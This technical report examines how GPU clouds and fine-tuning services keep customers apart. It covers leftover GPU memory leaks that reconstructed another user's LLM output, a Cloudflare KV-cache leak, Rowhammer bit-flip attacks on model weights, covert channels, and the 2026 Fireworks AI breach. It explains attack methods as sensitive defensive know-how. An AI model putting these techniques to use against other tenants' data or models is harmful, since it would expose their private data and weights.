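NVIDIA's zero-trust mode blocks the server's access to the card and can also stop the server from writing new firmware to it. The server's administrator can't turn the mode off without access to the card itself or its management controller, and in a well-run cloud only the provider has that access.

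NVIDIA offers an open-source tool, described in its *What is NICo?*, that automates the handover between customers. The steps in the table come mainly from NVIDIA's *Tenant Lifecycle Cleanup* and *Day 0, Day 1, and Day 2 Lifecycle*. GPU memory also needs clearing, but that is a separate subject.

| Where something could remain | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|
| Local drives | Erase them securely |
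| Main memory | Have the firmware overwrite it, or cut the power completely |
| Network card | Remove the customer's network settings, then check or reinstall the software and firmware |
| InfiniBand device | Reset it |
| Security chip | Clear it |
| Server firmware | Compare it with an approved version and restore the settings |
| Network addresses and routes | Withdraw them and return them to the pool |

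NICo keeps a server out of use if erasing its drives fails or the network card hasn't confirmed that it has left the old customer's networks. Some of its other checks are weaker. For main memory, it confirms that the setting that requests an overwrite is on, which doesn't prove that the memory is empty. Attestation, in which the server produces signed evidence of the software it started with, is off by default. Sites whose policy requires reinstalling all the firmware have to do so manually. Reinstalling the network card's firmware is safer if a customer has had access to the card, but less necessary if the provider has used zero-trust mode throughout.

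### Secure defaults or careful operators

vCluster argues that no boundary survives misconfiguration and that providers need several people to check their settings. The audit partly supports this view, since the providers could have avoided every one of these failures by following public advice. Nanos and colleagues also found that only a handful of the providers automatically track security announcements. Most of the others update on a fixed cycle of a month or longer.

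But several of the mistakes were defaults left unchanged. According to *Partitioning*, NVIDIA's network manager makes every server a full member of the default partition unless the operator changes this. By default, the BlueField card trusts the server's administrator, and Kubernetes lets all workloads communicate. These settings suit a cluster with one owner, where all the machines are supposed to work together. When the owner starts renting out parts of the cluster, the same settings expose customers to one another without causing any failure that would alert the operator.

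NVIDIA's *Practical Guidelines* rightly recommends a partition for each tenant and only limited membership in the default one. This seems more practical than deleting the default partition, which the network manager always creates and needs to reach the servers. Limited members can still query the manager, so the operator also has to restrict which queries it answers. The advice takes some work to follow. NVIDIA's *Infiniband Runbook* lists more than ten settings to change by hand at a site with several tenants, as well as an administrator password that is initially 123456.

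In its June 2026 post, NVIDIA conceded that InfiniBand's security features "remain underutilized" because fewer people understand InfiniBand than Ethernet, and that even a minor error could expose customers' data. The post introduced profiles that apply all the relevant settings at once. This should prevent many mistakes, but the operator still has to select a profile, and the General profile is for single-tenant clusters. A safer installer would require the operator to specify whether unrelated customers will share the network, and would block a second customer until the protections are on.

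Hedgehog would go further and have a central controller generate the network's configuration, so that isolation no longer depends on correct settings on each server. The company, which sells such a controller, estimates that a serious incident reaches about 72% of a cluster with an undivided network and about 4% of one that the switches divide by customer. The InfiniBand failures were also failures of network configuration, so a boundary in the network must still be configured correctly.

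Better defaults would have prevented the open partitions and the exposed network card, and they would help most where an operator is short of time. They would not have fixed the two-year-old software or the overly broad access of the dashboard's key. A provider can look for those problems as the testers did, by opening two accounts of its own and trying to get from one to the other. The tools that revealed the 532 names are part of a standard package, which one provider had already installed on the testers' machine.

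### Why large AI companies rent whole clusters

Large AI companies avoid most of these problems by renting entire clusters of physical servers. No other customer's containers run on their machines, and if the backend network serves only that cluster, a mistake with the default partition exposes the company's servers only to each other. They can also run their own Kubernetes and store their own logs. Nanos and colleagues attribute the practice to security but don't quote any of the companies. Another likely reason is that the largest training runs need a whole cluster.

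A provider can still have access to a cluster that one customer rents in full. In the cluster with the 80 visible machines, one of the provider's keys gave full control of every server. The large companies have to limit the provider to read-only access. They also have to make sure it has wiped the network cards and firmware, because someone else may have rented the cluster before them.

A customer who needs one small adapter can't rent a cluster to train it, but a fine-tuning company with enough customers can rent one and share it only among them. The customers then have to trust the company to keep them apart, but they no longer depend on how well the GPU cloud separates the company from other tenants.

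## GPU memory that customers share or reuse

A fine-tuning company with a cluster to itself still has to decide how its customers will share the GPUs. Two customers can use one GPU at the same time or one after the other, and either way their data pass through the same memory. Storage permissions and network partitions don't protect data in that memory, so customers depend on the GPU's hardware, its driver and the training program to keep their data apart.

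### Time-slicing and hardware partitions

Most of a GPU's memory is DRAM, the same type of memory that ordinary computers use as main memory. DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge. The GPU also has much smaller and faster memories next to its arithmetic units, including a scratch area called local memory. A job runs on the GPU as a long series of short routines, each performing one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. To multiply matrices, a routine copies pieces of them into local memory, computes with them there and writes the result to the DRAM.

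Under time-slicing, customers' routines take turns on the whole GPU. Each program has its own table that translates its addresses into DRAM locations, so it has no address for another customer's data. But all customers' data are in the same memory chips, and their routines use the same local memory and caches one after another.

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which NVIDIA introduced with its A100 in 2020, instead divides a GPU into as many as seven hardware partitions. Each partition has its own compute units, memory, part of the cache, and path to its memory. The partitions come in a few fixed sizes, so some capacity can go to waste. Many cheaper GPUs don't support MIG, including the RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out.

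### Reading what another program left behind

Clearing local memory after each routine takes time, and some GPUs didn't do it. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes how a routine on these GPUs could read data the previous routine had left there, even if that routine belonged to another user. The attacker needed only permission to run GPU programs on the same machine. The attack worked across containers and could take fewer than ten lines of code.

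The researchers used the flaw to follow someone else's conversation with a language model. Their GPU, an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, has 84 compute units with 64 KB of local memory each, so one reading yielded about 5.5 MB. The model had 7 billion weights in roughly 33 layers, and the readings totaled about 181 MB per query.

That is far less than the whole model, but the attacker didn't need the rest. About 80 MB of the leaked data were fragments of weights, enough to recognize which openly available model the victim was running, and the attacker could then download it. The model's last layer takes a list of numbers only about 4 KB long and turns it into the next token. The list fits into local memory, where the attacker could find it because there were zeros on either side. Multiplying it by the downloaded weights gave the victim's next token. The reconstructed text had some repeated, missing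 or wrong words but was easy to follow. (To keep the demonstration simple, the researchers had replaced one routine in the victim's software with a more typical version.)

A private adapter would probably not have protected the conversation. Adapters usually leave the last layer unchanged, so the attacker could still use the downloaded weights to turn the leaked list into the right token. Trail of Bits didn't test the attack on training, where it could in principle be worse because adapter matrices are small. For a layer that is 4,096 numbers wide, each of the two matrices in a rank-16 adapter takes up 131 KB, a fraction of what one reading yields, so an attacker who listened long enough might collect an adapter matrix by matrix.

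Trail of Bits tested 11 devices from seven makers and also asked the makers themselves.

| Maker | Affected? | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Yes | An optional operating mode, available from May 2024 |
| Apple | Yes | Fixed in A17 and M3 chips; an M2 laptop still leaked in January 2024 |
| Qualcomm | Yes | New firmware for some devices |
| Imagination | Some devices, according to Google | New driver software in December 2023 |
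| NVIDIA and Arm | No, according to the makers | None needed |
| Intel | No leak in the tests | None needed |

Of the affected makers, AMD matters most to fine-tuning companies because it sells GPUs for data centers. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* explains that the new mode stops programs from running in parallel on the GPU and clears registers, another small and fast kind of memory, between them. An administrator has to turn the mode on, and AMD expects it to slow down GPUs that several programs would otherwise use at once, so it reduces performance most where sharing is most useful. AMD dates the firmware fix that separates virtual machines on its MI210 data center GPU to June 2025, almost 17 months after the flaw became public.

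The GPU has to run a customer's routine and wipe local memory in one step that no other routine can interrupt. An open-source driver for AMD GPUs instead wiped the memory in a separate routine that ran after the customer's. According to Trail of Bits, an attacker's routine could be waiting in the queue between the two.

NVIDIA's GPUs were immune, possibly because academic researchers had previously found leaks of this kind in the company's GPUs. Trail of Bits thought large cloud companies were unlikely to share GPUs in a way that exposed them to such leaks, but it couldn't be sure because the companies publish too little about their systems.

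### One customer's text in another customer's answer

Clearing GPU memory between programs does not keep customers' data apart when one program serves them all, as in Workers AI, Cloudflare's service for running open models. Between August 27 and September 9, 2026, Workers AI sent 155 responses that contained text from other customers' requests. The service only answers prompts, but a training program that customers share can leak data in the same way.

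The leak came from the KV cache. For each token of a prompt, a language model computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, and stores them in this cache to avoid reprocessing the whole prompt for every new token. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer*, a post from early August 2026, explains that the cache usually fills a GPU's memory before the weights do. Hundreds of requests therefore share one pool of memory, divided into pages. When a request ends, the program gives its pages to another request without erasing them, because the new request is supposed to overwrite them and skipping the erasure saves time.

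Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) traces the leak to a configuration error combined with a bug. The configuration allowed customers to send GLM-5.3 prompts of up to 1,048,576 tokens, but the pool on the machines that read the prompts had room for only 681,280. Cloudflare knew this before the launch but, according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (2026), expected SGLang, the open-source program that ran the model, to reject longer prompts with an error message.

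SGLang marked these prompts as rejected and replaced each with a one-token placeholder. But Cloudflare used one group of GPUs to read prompts and another to write answers, and sent the cache between them over RDMA. In this setup, a later step checked only whether the request had finished, not whether SGLang had rejected it, so the request continued. The first group filled one page, for the placeholder. The second group then read all the pages reserved for the full prompt, and the other pages still held keys and values from earlier customers. The model wrote a fluent answer based on that data, and the customer received it with a success code.

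Cloudflare's pre-launch tests had missed the problem because they checked status codes and speed rather than the content of the answers. Cornelißen notes that another SGLang user had reported the bug on July 6, but as a source of nonsense output. Gadi Evron, a security researcher at Knostic, reported the leak on September 8. Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026) recounts that Cloudflare reproduced the leak within 25 minutes of declaring an incident the next day, took the model offline and restored it that evening. The public status page mentioned only "increased errors". The full explanation followed almost seven weeks later and doesn't specify whether Cloudflare contacted the customers whose text had leaked.

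Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw on purpose. An attacker could have done so just by sending long prompts, but could not have chosen whose text came back.

The repaired pool holds about 2.04 million tokens, nearly twice the longest permitted prompt, and SGLang now rejects prompts that are too long before any data move between machines. Cloudflare also compares the pool size with the prompt limit before each launch. At the same time, the SGLang team fixed a related group of flaws that had been in standard configurations since early 2025. If a customer cancelled a request while the first group of GPUs was still sending its cache, the late data could be written to pages that by then belonged to someone else.

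In its August post, Cloudflare had described a defense against mix-ups in the cache. Each page gets a tag that changes whenever the page is assigned to a new request, and the program checks the tags before reading. The check reduced throughput by less than 1%. It probably wouldn't have stopped this leak, even if Cloudflare had switched it on for GLM-5.3, because the pages belonged to the request that read them but contained the wrong data. Erasing each page when it was reassigned would have prevented the leak, and the customer would have received a bad answer instead of a stranger's text. SGLang also offers a checksum that compares the cache before and after its transfer, but Cornelißen reports that it is off by default and doesn't yet cover every model design.

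A program that trains several customers' adapters on one base model meets most of the same conditions. It reserves a large block of GPU memory when it starts and allocates parts of it as batches arrive. PyTorch, the library behind most training software, reuses these parts without clearing them unless the programmer tells it to. The program also has a maximum length for examples, and it may split work between machines that each have their own limit. If one component shortens an example and another still uses the full length, the training step can include numbers from an earlier customer's batch.

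The result would be harder to notice than at Cloudflare because a customer of a training service mostly gets back loss values and weights, in which nobody can recognize another customer's text. The stray numbers would affect the gradients, and their effect would remain in the adapter. Reinforcement learning is closer to the Cloudflare case because the answers usually come from an engine like SGLang, with the same kind of cache. A provider can test for both problems by filling the memory with a recognizable pattern, running examples of every permitted length and checking that the pattern never reaches the results.

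### Flipping bits in a neighbor's model

The third danger is that an attacker can corrupt a victim's data without access to it, by repeatedly reading nearby memory. DRAM stores bits in rows, and each read from a row drains a little charge from the rows next to it. The memory refreshes all rows many times a second to prevent errors, but if a program reads one row often enough between two refreshes, a bit in an adjacent row can flip from 0 to 1 or vice versa. This effect, called Rowhammer, had been known on ordinary computers for over a decade when *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that it also occurs on an NVIDIA GPU.

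The three researchers, from the University of Toronto, used an RTX A6000 with 48 GB of GDDR6, a type of DRAM made for graphics cards. NVIDIA doesn't publish which addresses lie in adjacent rows, so they first worked this out by timing memory accesses. They then ran many threads in parallel and came close to the maximum of 500,000 row activations per refresh period. The memory has a built-in defense that detects heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbors early. The researchers got around it by accessing up to 24 rows in rotation, more than the defense could track.

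An attacker would first hammer their own memory to find weak cells, then release those cells and arrange for the victim's weights to be stored there. This is possible under time-slicing, where both customers' data can be in the same bank, a section of a memory chip. The researchers tested four banks and found eight bit flips, with at least one in each bank.

Eight flips are very few among billions of weights, but a single one can be enough. A common 16-bit format stores a number as

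x = ± 2^(e − 15) · (1 + f/1024)

where the exponent e has five bits and the fraction f has ten. For a weight of 0.5, e is 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the first bit gives 11110, which is 30, and the weight becomes 2^15, or 32,768. One such weight can drown out everything else that its layer computes. Lin and colleagues tried this on five image-recognition models, and a single flip reduced accuracy by 56% to 80%.

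Language models often use another 16-bit format, bfloat16, which has eight exponent bits. The same flip then multiplies a small weight by 2^128, about 3 followed by 38 zeros. In training, this probably causes an overflow that ruins the step, which the customer would notice. Flips in less important bits are harder to notice. If one hits an adapter, the next checkpoint preserves it. When several customers share a base model, a flip in it affects all their adapters, which learn to work with the damaged copy and may perform worse once the provider loads an intact one.

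The Toronto group found no bit flips when it tried the attack on an RTX 3080 and an A100. The A100 uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that are standard in the data center GPUs used for large training runs. The A100 result is encouraging for providers, but it doesn't prove that HBM is immune, because other researchers, using special test equipment, had flipped bits in an older generation of HBM after about 20,000 activations.

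### Successors that defeat error correction

NVIDIA recommends turning on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits that the memory uses to detect and repair errors. On the A6000, ECC takes up 3 of the 48 GB of memory (6.25%) and slows down AI models by up to 10%. Amazon and Google let customers turn it off. In each 16-byte block, ECC can repair one flipped bit and can detect two but not repair them. If three bits flip, it may change the wrong bit and return the damaged data as if it were correct.

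ECC was enough against GPUHammer and three attacks that followed, GeForge, GPUBreach and GDDRHammer. It was not enough against a much stronger attack that a group including all three GPUHammer researchers published in September 2026. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares the five attacks on the same type of GPU, using the figures from each paper.

| Attack | Flips per GB on an A6000 | What the attacker could do |
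|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Damage a model |
| GeForge | 18 | Take over the machine, if a protection called the IOMMU was off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Take over the machine even with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Take over the machine, if the IOMMU was off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Take over the machine even with ECC on |

The IOMMU is a part of the computer that limits which areas of main memory a device can reach. All four later attacks target the tables that translate a program's addresses into places in GPU memory. An attacker who changes the right entry can reach other customers' memory and then work toward control of the whole machine. Rowhammer, previously a way to damage another customer's model, may therefore also be a way to copy it.

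GPUThor produces more bit flips than earlier attacks because its timing is better. Earlier attacks spent much of their time on decoy rows, which draw the memory's defense away from the useful rows. The Toronto group found that the defense acts only about once in 72 refresh intervals, so the attacker needs decoys only briefly and can spend most of the time on the useful rows. This raised the activation rate of each useful row to 6.6 times that of the earlier patterns. On the most vulnerable card, an A5000, the attack produced more than 377,000 flips per GB.

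With so many flips, some fall into the same 16-byte block. In four banks on each of four GPU models, Lin and colleagues counted 387 double flips and two triple flips. When they turned on ECC on the A6000, the attack still caused about one error an hour that ECC couldn't repair. Such an error stops every job on the GPU until somebody resets the GPU, which can take 20 minutes in a cloud. An attacker can also use double flips for more than sabotage, because the GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to shut down after detecting one, and during that time the attacker's program can act on the corrupted data.

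Providers should still leave ECC on. With ECC, an attack that would otherwise yield thousands of usable bit flips yields very few and regularly crashes the GPU, which is easy to notice. ECC also counts the errors it repairs, so an operator can watch for a sudden rise. But not every provider lets customers turn it on. The researchers rented three of their four GPU models from a cloud provider that didn't.

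All four are workstation cards with GDDR6, so the results provide little evidence about a fine-tuning company that trains on A100s or newer data center GPUs. They matter more for small jobs, which a provider may well put on cheaper cards. Where MIG is available, it should also protect a neighbor's data, because customers in different partitions don't use the same memory banks.

### What leaks across partitions and links

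Jobs on the same hardware slow one another down, even if none can read or change another's memory. In a side channel, an attacker measures these delays to infer information about a neighboring job. A covert channel uses the same delays to send messages deliberately, which requires a cooperating program on the victim's side.

In *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (2023), Zhang, Allen and colleagues found that MIG partitions on the same GPU shared a cache for address translations. Two programs in different partitions could communicate by filling the cache and timing the effect. This covert channel required both programs to cooperate, so it revealed nothing about a neighbor who didn't take part. But a thief could smuggle code into a customer's training container, for instance in a poisoned software package. Even if the provider had blocked the container's internet access, the code could use the channel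 to pass data to an accomplice in another partition.

Links between GPUs also leak information. In *Spy in the GPU-box* (2023), Dutta and colleagues showed that a program on one GPU could use the link to time another GPU's cache. They could tell which application was running there and estimate the number of neurons in a layer of a neural network. In *NVBleed* (2025), Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues measured congestion on the link and read its performance counters. They distinguished 18 scientific and AI applications, scoring up to 97.78% on a measure that combines false alarms and misses. Information also leaked between virtual machines on Google's cloud.

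These attacks recovered the kind of information that the dashboard key in the SemiAnalysis audit exposed, such as the type and size of the running job, but not training examples or weights. However, the covert channel in *NVBleed* carried more than 70 kilobits per second, with errors in almost 5% of the bits. At that rate, an accomplice inside a customer's job could send out an 84 MB adapter in under three hours, plus time to correct errors.

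The KV cache can also leak information through response times. Some services save computing time by reusing cached pages when a new prompt begins with the same words as a recent one. The answer then arrives faster, so an attacker can test guesses about other customers' prompts by timing the responses. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) proposes detecting sensitive passages and reusing only the others across customers. A company that sells fine-tuned models can avoid the problem more simply by never reusing pages across customers. It would lose little useful reuse, because keys and values computed with one customer's adapter are generally wrong for another's.

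### Whole GPUs, cleared between jobs

A provider can avoid many of these attacks by giving each customer whole GPUs and clearing their memory before the next customer's job. The table gives a judgment on each attack, assuming the provider does both.

| Attack | Does it still work? | What else would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading leftover local memory | No | Nothing more needed |
| Flipping bits in a neighbor's model | No | Nothing more needed |
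| Signaling between MIG partitions | No | Nothing more needed |
| Flipping bits to take over the host | Yes, on vulnerable GPUs | A separate virtual machine for each customer |
| Timing the links between GPUs | Yes | Dividing the links along with the GPUs |
| Leaking old data inside one program | Yes, if customers share the program | Clearing or checking memory inside it |

An attacker can still take over the host by hammering a GPU that only they are using. Giving each customer a separate virtual machine, with the GPU and its driver inside it, should confine the damage, as it should for attacks on NVIDIA's toolkit.

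Clearing a GPU's memory between customers takes little time. An A6000 can write about 768 GB per second, so it can overwrite its 48 GB in less than a tenth of a second. Reaching all of the memory is harder. A program that fills all the memory it can get with zeros misses the areas that the driver reserves for itself, and it may not clear registers or local memory. An operator should therefore use the GPU maker's clearing procedure and then check the result. Trail of Bits published the two programs it used to test for LeftoverLocals. One writes a known value into local memory, and the other looks for that value afterward.

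Main memory and local disks need to be wiped just as they are when a whole server is reassigned to another customer, because training jobs often move optimizer states or cached data there when GPU memory is full. In September 2026, Cloudflare (2026) disclosed a flaw in its container service that could expose data that earlier customers' workloads had left on disk.

The larger drawback is idle hardware, because many small jobs use only a fraction of a GPU, like those in the university cluster that Sheinberg and colleagues measured. MIG is a reasonable compromise for small jobs on data center GPUs, since the known leaks between partitions require an accomplice. Time-slicing between customers who don't trust each other is much harder to justify, especially on cards with GDDR6. Services like Tinker, whose customers share one program, must clear each piece of memory within that program whenever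 it passes from one customer to another.

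## The Fireworks AI breach of October 2026

Most of the barriers described so far separate customers from one another. In October 2026, criminals bypassed these barriers at Fireworks AI by using the company's own credentials and machines. Fireworks trains and runs models for more than 10,000 customers, including Notion, which makes workplace software, and Cursor, which makes AI coding tools.

### Two break-ins in three weeks

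On October 6, Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. It published a first bulletin three days later and a fuller one on November 9. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) compares the two. According to the first, an attacker had read the environment variables of evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs. Some customers had stored the keys and tokens their jobs used to log in to other services in these variables. At that point, Fireworks had no evidence that anyone had reached customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic (the prompts and answers of models in use).

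The second break-in began on October 23, when attackers got into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day, an attacker moved from there to the machines and ran what Fireworks calls "an unauthorized workload that led to additional customer data impact", according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). Fireworks noticed the same day. After October 25, it saw no more successful intrusions into the systems that customers use, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the November bulletin.

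| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| October 6 | Fireworks discovers the misuse of its credentials |
| October 7 | An attacker opens storage that belongs to Uber |
| October 9 | Fireworks publishes its first bulletin; Uber learns of the theft of credentials |
| October 23 | Attackers break into the cloud provider |
| October 24 | An attacker runs a program on Fireworks' development machines |
| October 29 | An attacker distributes malicious software through Cursor |
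| November 2 | Fireworks informs Notion |
| November 9 | Fireworks publishes the fuller bulletin |

Fireworks has not disclosed how the attacker obtained the company's internal credentials. It linked the October 6 misuse to a financially motivated criminal group, but did not identify who was behind the October 24 break-in. David points out that no public statement confirms that the thefts from Uber, Cursor and Notion resulted from a single intrusion, so more than one group may have been involved.

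Fireworks was one of many targets. *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) lists nine companies that disclosed attacks in October, plus three added in early November. The attackers mainly looked for stored keys to language models, which criminals can resell while the keys' owners pay the bills, a practice called LLMjacking.

### What the attackers took

The November bulletin added account and billing information to the list of stolen data. 杨 mentions addresses, invoices, balances and usage records, along with the names, descriptions and creation dates of customers' resources. Fireworks did not store payment card numbers. Like the project names in the SemiAnalysis audit, the resource names and descriptions could reveal a customer's products or clients.

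The attackers also got "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by Claims Journal. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the October 24 theft involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

"Incomplete models" could mean weights from unfinished training or partial copies of finished weights. 杨 interprets it as weights from unfinished training. That would be worse for the customers, because a checkpoint from the middle of a job may perform almost as well as the final version, while a large model with missing files is of little use to a thief. An adapter usually fits in a single file, so a thief is likely to get all of it or none.

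Fireworks' assessment changed considerably in the 34 days between its discovery of the misuse and its second bulletin. Its first statement may well have accurately described what it knew at the time. But customers who took "no evidence" to mean that their datasets were safe would have had no reason to remove them before the October 24 break-in. When a provider loses control of its credentials, customers should assume that everything those credentials could open is exposed, at least until an investigation has ruled it out.

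### Data at Fireworks and data behind its keys

Notion's data was in Fireworks' own systems. Notion used Fireworks to run open-weight models and to classify conversations with its AI assistant, for a feature that helped customers understand how they were using the assistant. On November 2, Fireworks told Notion that attackers had accessed a small set of Notion's data, which turned out to be artificial test data (Notion, 2026). Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning and deleted everything it had at Fireworks on November 4. On November 6, Fireworks warned that the attackers might have accessed real customer data too. The final dataset contained chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces.

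Deleting the data was sensible, but it could not affect copies that the attackers already had. Fireworks also still had at least one copy, since it gave Notion the affected dataset on November 8, perhaps from material set aside for the investigation. Notion's earlier decision to leave out labels did more to limit the harm, because for the vast majority of affected workspaces, the transcripts did not show who had written them or where. Their content could still identify people, and Notion advised customers to replace any passwords or keys they had pasted into a chat.

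Cursor's data was in a storage bucket that Cursor controlled. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, an attacker obtained a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks and copied records of coding agents' work, mostly from 2025. Cursor was permitted to train models on these records. The key was read-only, so the attacker could not add examples to the bucket that would teach a model to misbehave.

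The attacker's key could only read training data, but a few of the records contained credentials that nobody had removed. The attacker used them to get into some of Cursor's business tools, which held archived source code, customer support conversations and more credentials. On October 29, the attacker used one of the credentials found there to place malicious copies of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in the cache from which Cursor's users install extensions. At most 5,000 users may have received a malicious copy before Cursor removed them about 11 hours later.

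Uber also kept its data in its own cloud storage, in an environment it had built for its provider's work. Uber did not name the provider in its notices to state authorities but confirmed that it was Fireworks, according to Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers*. The attacker took images of driver's licenses, along with names, addresses, dates of birth and license numbers. Oversight Institute's *Uber Breach Reveals Third-Party Cloud Security Risks* reports that the breach affected 149,346 people. It also reports that Uber's own security team managed the storage, but monitoring raised no alert because the credentials were valid.

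The attacker accessed Uber's storage a day after Fireworks discovered the misuse. Uber learned of the stolen credentials two days later and cut the connection, and by October 13 an investigation had established that someone had used them to access its data, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen In Data Breach* (2026). A warning on October 6 might have prevented the theft, though Fireworks may not have known yet which customers were at risk. A provider that keeps an up-to-date list of every outside system its credentials can access could warn all the owners within hours.

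| Customer | Where the data was | What limited the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Notion | Fireworks' systems | Most transcripts did not identify the author or workspace |
| Cursor | Cursor's storage | The key could not change the training data |
| Uber | Uber's storage | The credentials opened no other Uber systems |

The last entry comes from CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver's License Records* (2026). Uber's separate environment limited the attacker to one collection of data, but it could not protect that collection from someone with the provider's credentials.

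Customers who keep a dataset in their own storage are therefore only partly protected. They decide what goes into it, can watch who reads it and can cut off access without waiting for the provider. But while a job needs the data, anyone who can act as the provider can read it too. Fireworks' access tokens contain customer numbers that keep customers out of one another's storage, but these would not stop an attacker who could make Fireworks issue a valid token for each customer. Temporary tokens are still safer than a fixed key, which an attacker can copy once and use until someone cancels it.

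### Why separating customers didn't help

A provider needs accounts that work across customers, because its scheduler starts everyone's jobs, its billing system counts everyone's usage, and its engineers repair whatever fails. The software that separates customers treats these accounts as legitimate and lets them through. Even if Fireworks had run each customer's evaluation jobs in a virtual machine on a dedicated server, an attacker with the right internal credentials could have read the keys stored for those jobs. Giving each job an identity with narrow permissions, as Vertex AI allows, limits what the job can access but doesn't limit the provider's own access.

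Fireworks described the number of affected accounts as limited. The number may have been limited because Fireworks responded quickly, or because the attackers mainly wanted keys to language models, so it does not show that the credentials could have opened only those accounts.

Much of a provider's internal work doesn't require access to customers' content. A billing system needs a job's token count, but not the tokens themselves, and a scheduler needs a checkpoint's location and size, but not its weights. However, a scheduler that can start jobs in any customer's name can indirectly read whatever those jobs can read, so the right to start jobs needs as much protection as direct access to the files.

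Where staff or software do need access to content, the provider can divide up that access. If 10,000 customers are split into 100 equal groups, each with its own credential, a thief who steals one credential can open 100 accounts instead of 10,000. An attacker who took over the component that issues the credentials would still get everything, but few people and programs would need to use it. The provider can also require a second person to approve each engineer's request for access, as Microsoft does before employees can see flagged prompts.

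Credentials that expire quickly are better at preventing the resale of model access than the theft of weights. Read and McCarthy followed two keys stolen in the October breaches. The attackers tested both within 30 minutes of the reported theft, but waited four days before using one of them heavily. They then made about 800,000 calls in 30 hours, until someone stopped them. A key that expired after 12 hours would have been useless by the time the heavy use began. But a thief can start copying weights immediately, and at 1 Gbit/s can copy 225 GB in half an hour, or almost 2,700 adapters of 84 MB each.

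### What Fireworks and its customers changed

According to 杨, Fireworks revoked and replaced the affected credentials and service accounts, removed unnecessary permissions, and blocked attackers from creating new credentials. Without that block, an intruder with enough rights could create a spare account and return after the provider closed the original one. Fireworks also restricted network connections and storage access, and improved its logging.

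These steps were necessary, but revoking credentials blocks only access that depends on those credentials. Fireworks started containing the first break-in on October 6, but an attacker still reached customers' data through the cloud provider on October 24. Customers had also stored keys to outside services with Fireworks, and only the customers or those services could cancel them.

Fireworks moved training jobs for its Fireworks Lab product to an isolated environment with additional network and storage protections. This should help against an attack like the one on October 24, in which a program on development machines led to the loss of customers' data. It would help much less against a repeat of the October 6 incident if the same internal credentials could also open the new environment. To make the isolation effective, Fireworks would need separate administrator accounts for that environment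 that can't be reached from a development machine.

The company also temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves, both for training and for batch inference, in which a model processes a whole file of prompts. This kept anyone with a stolen customer login from simply downloading that customer's datasets, and it limited how much new data built up during the investigation. It didn't protect against an attacker who could read the storage directly, and it made it harder for customers to get their own files. The suspension seems reasonable as an emergency measure, but a provider can't run a training service this way for long.

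Cursor and Notion, both customers, stopped running models through Fireworks. Where possible, Cursor also restricted the networks from which service providers can use its credentials. This would stop a thief from using a stolen key on an outside machine. An attacker who runs programs on the provider's own machines, as someone did on October 24, might still be able to use the key from an approved address.

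The Oversight Institute recommends watching for bulk downloads and for access at unusual hours or from new locations. Such monitoring might have alerted Uber even though the credentials were valid. The institute also advises customers to ask whether a provider needs original identity documents or only certain details from them. A provider that extracts those details needs the images, but the customer can delete each image from the shared storage once the provider has processed it. Cursor could similarly have removed old records from its bucket. Most were from 2025, so they were at least nine months old when the attacker copied them.

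### What a training service still has to keep

According to 杨, three Fireworks products store no customer data by default: the inference service, a component called Nexus, and the Training SDK, which stayed available while dataset uploads were suspended. Fireworks found no evidence that prompts or answers had leaked. This is more convincing than its similar assurance in October because a service that doesn't store prompts leaves an attacker little to find.

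However, the default applied to particular products, not to particular kinds of data. Notion's users had typed the leaked conversations into an AI assistant, and the conversations leaked because Notion later gave them to Fireworks as a dataset for classification. Fireworks' statement about prompts can therefore be true even though an attacker obtained text that people had written as prompts. A customer who relies on such a default has to check every way the same text reaches the provider.

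Training also requires more storage than answering prompts does. The table gives a rough judgment of the shortest time a service could keep each kind of material.

| Material | Shortest practical storage time |
|---|---|
| Training examples | None if the customer sends them in batches, otherwise until the job ends |
| Checkpoints for resuming a job | Until the next checkpoint is complete |
| Finished weights | Until the customer has downloaded them, or as long as the model is in use |
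| Keys to customers' systems | As long as a job needs them |
| Billing records | Often years, for accounting and taxes |
| Security logs | Longer than an investigation is likely to take |

Without stored checkpoints, a service would have to restart a training job from the beginning whenever a machine failed. Fireworks normally keeps checkpoints for 30 days, which lets customers return to an earlier version but is much longer than resuming a job requires. Deleting security logs early, however, mainly helps the attacker. Fireworks was still establishing the effects of the October 6 misuse more than 30 days later. Security logs can record who opened which file without including its contents.

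How much a shorter storage time helps depends on how long an attacker has access. Suppose a service completes J jobs a day and keeps their checkpoints for R days. An attacker with access for T days can then copy checkpoints from about

J × (R + T)

jobs. With 100 jobs a day and 30 days of storage, a very brief break-in exposes about 3,000 jobs, compared with 100 if the service deletes checkpoints after one day. If the attacker has access for 20 days, the numbers are 5,000 and 2,100. Deleting data early is therefore a good defense against a short break-in, but loses much of its value if the provider takes weeks to notice the attacker.

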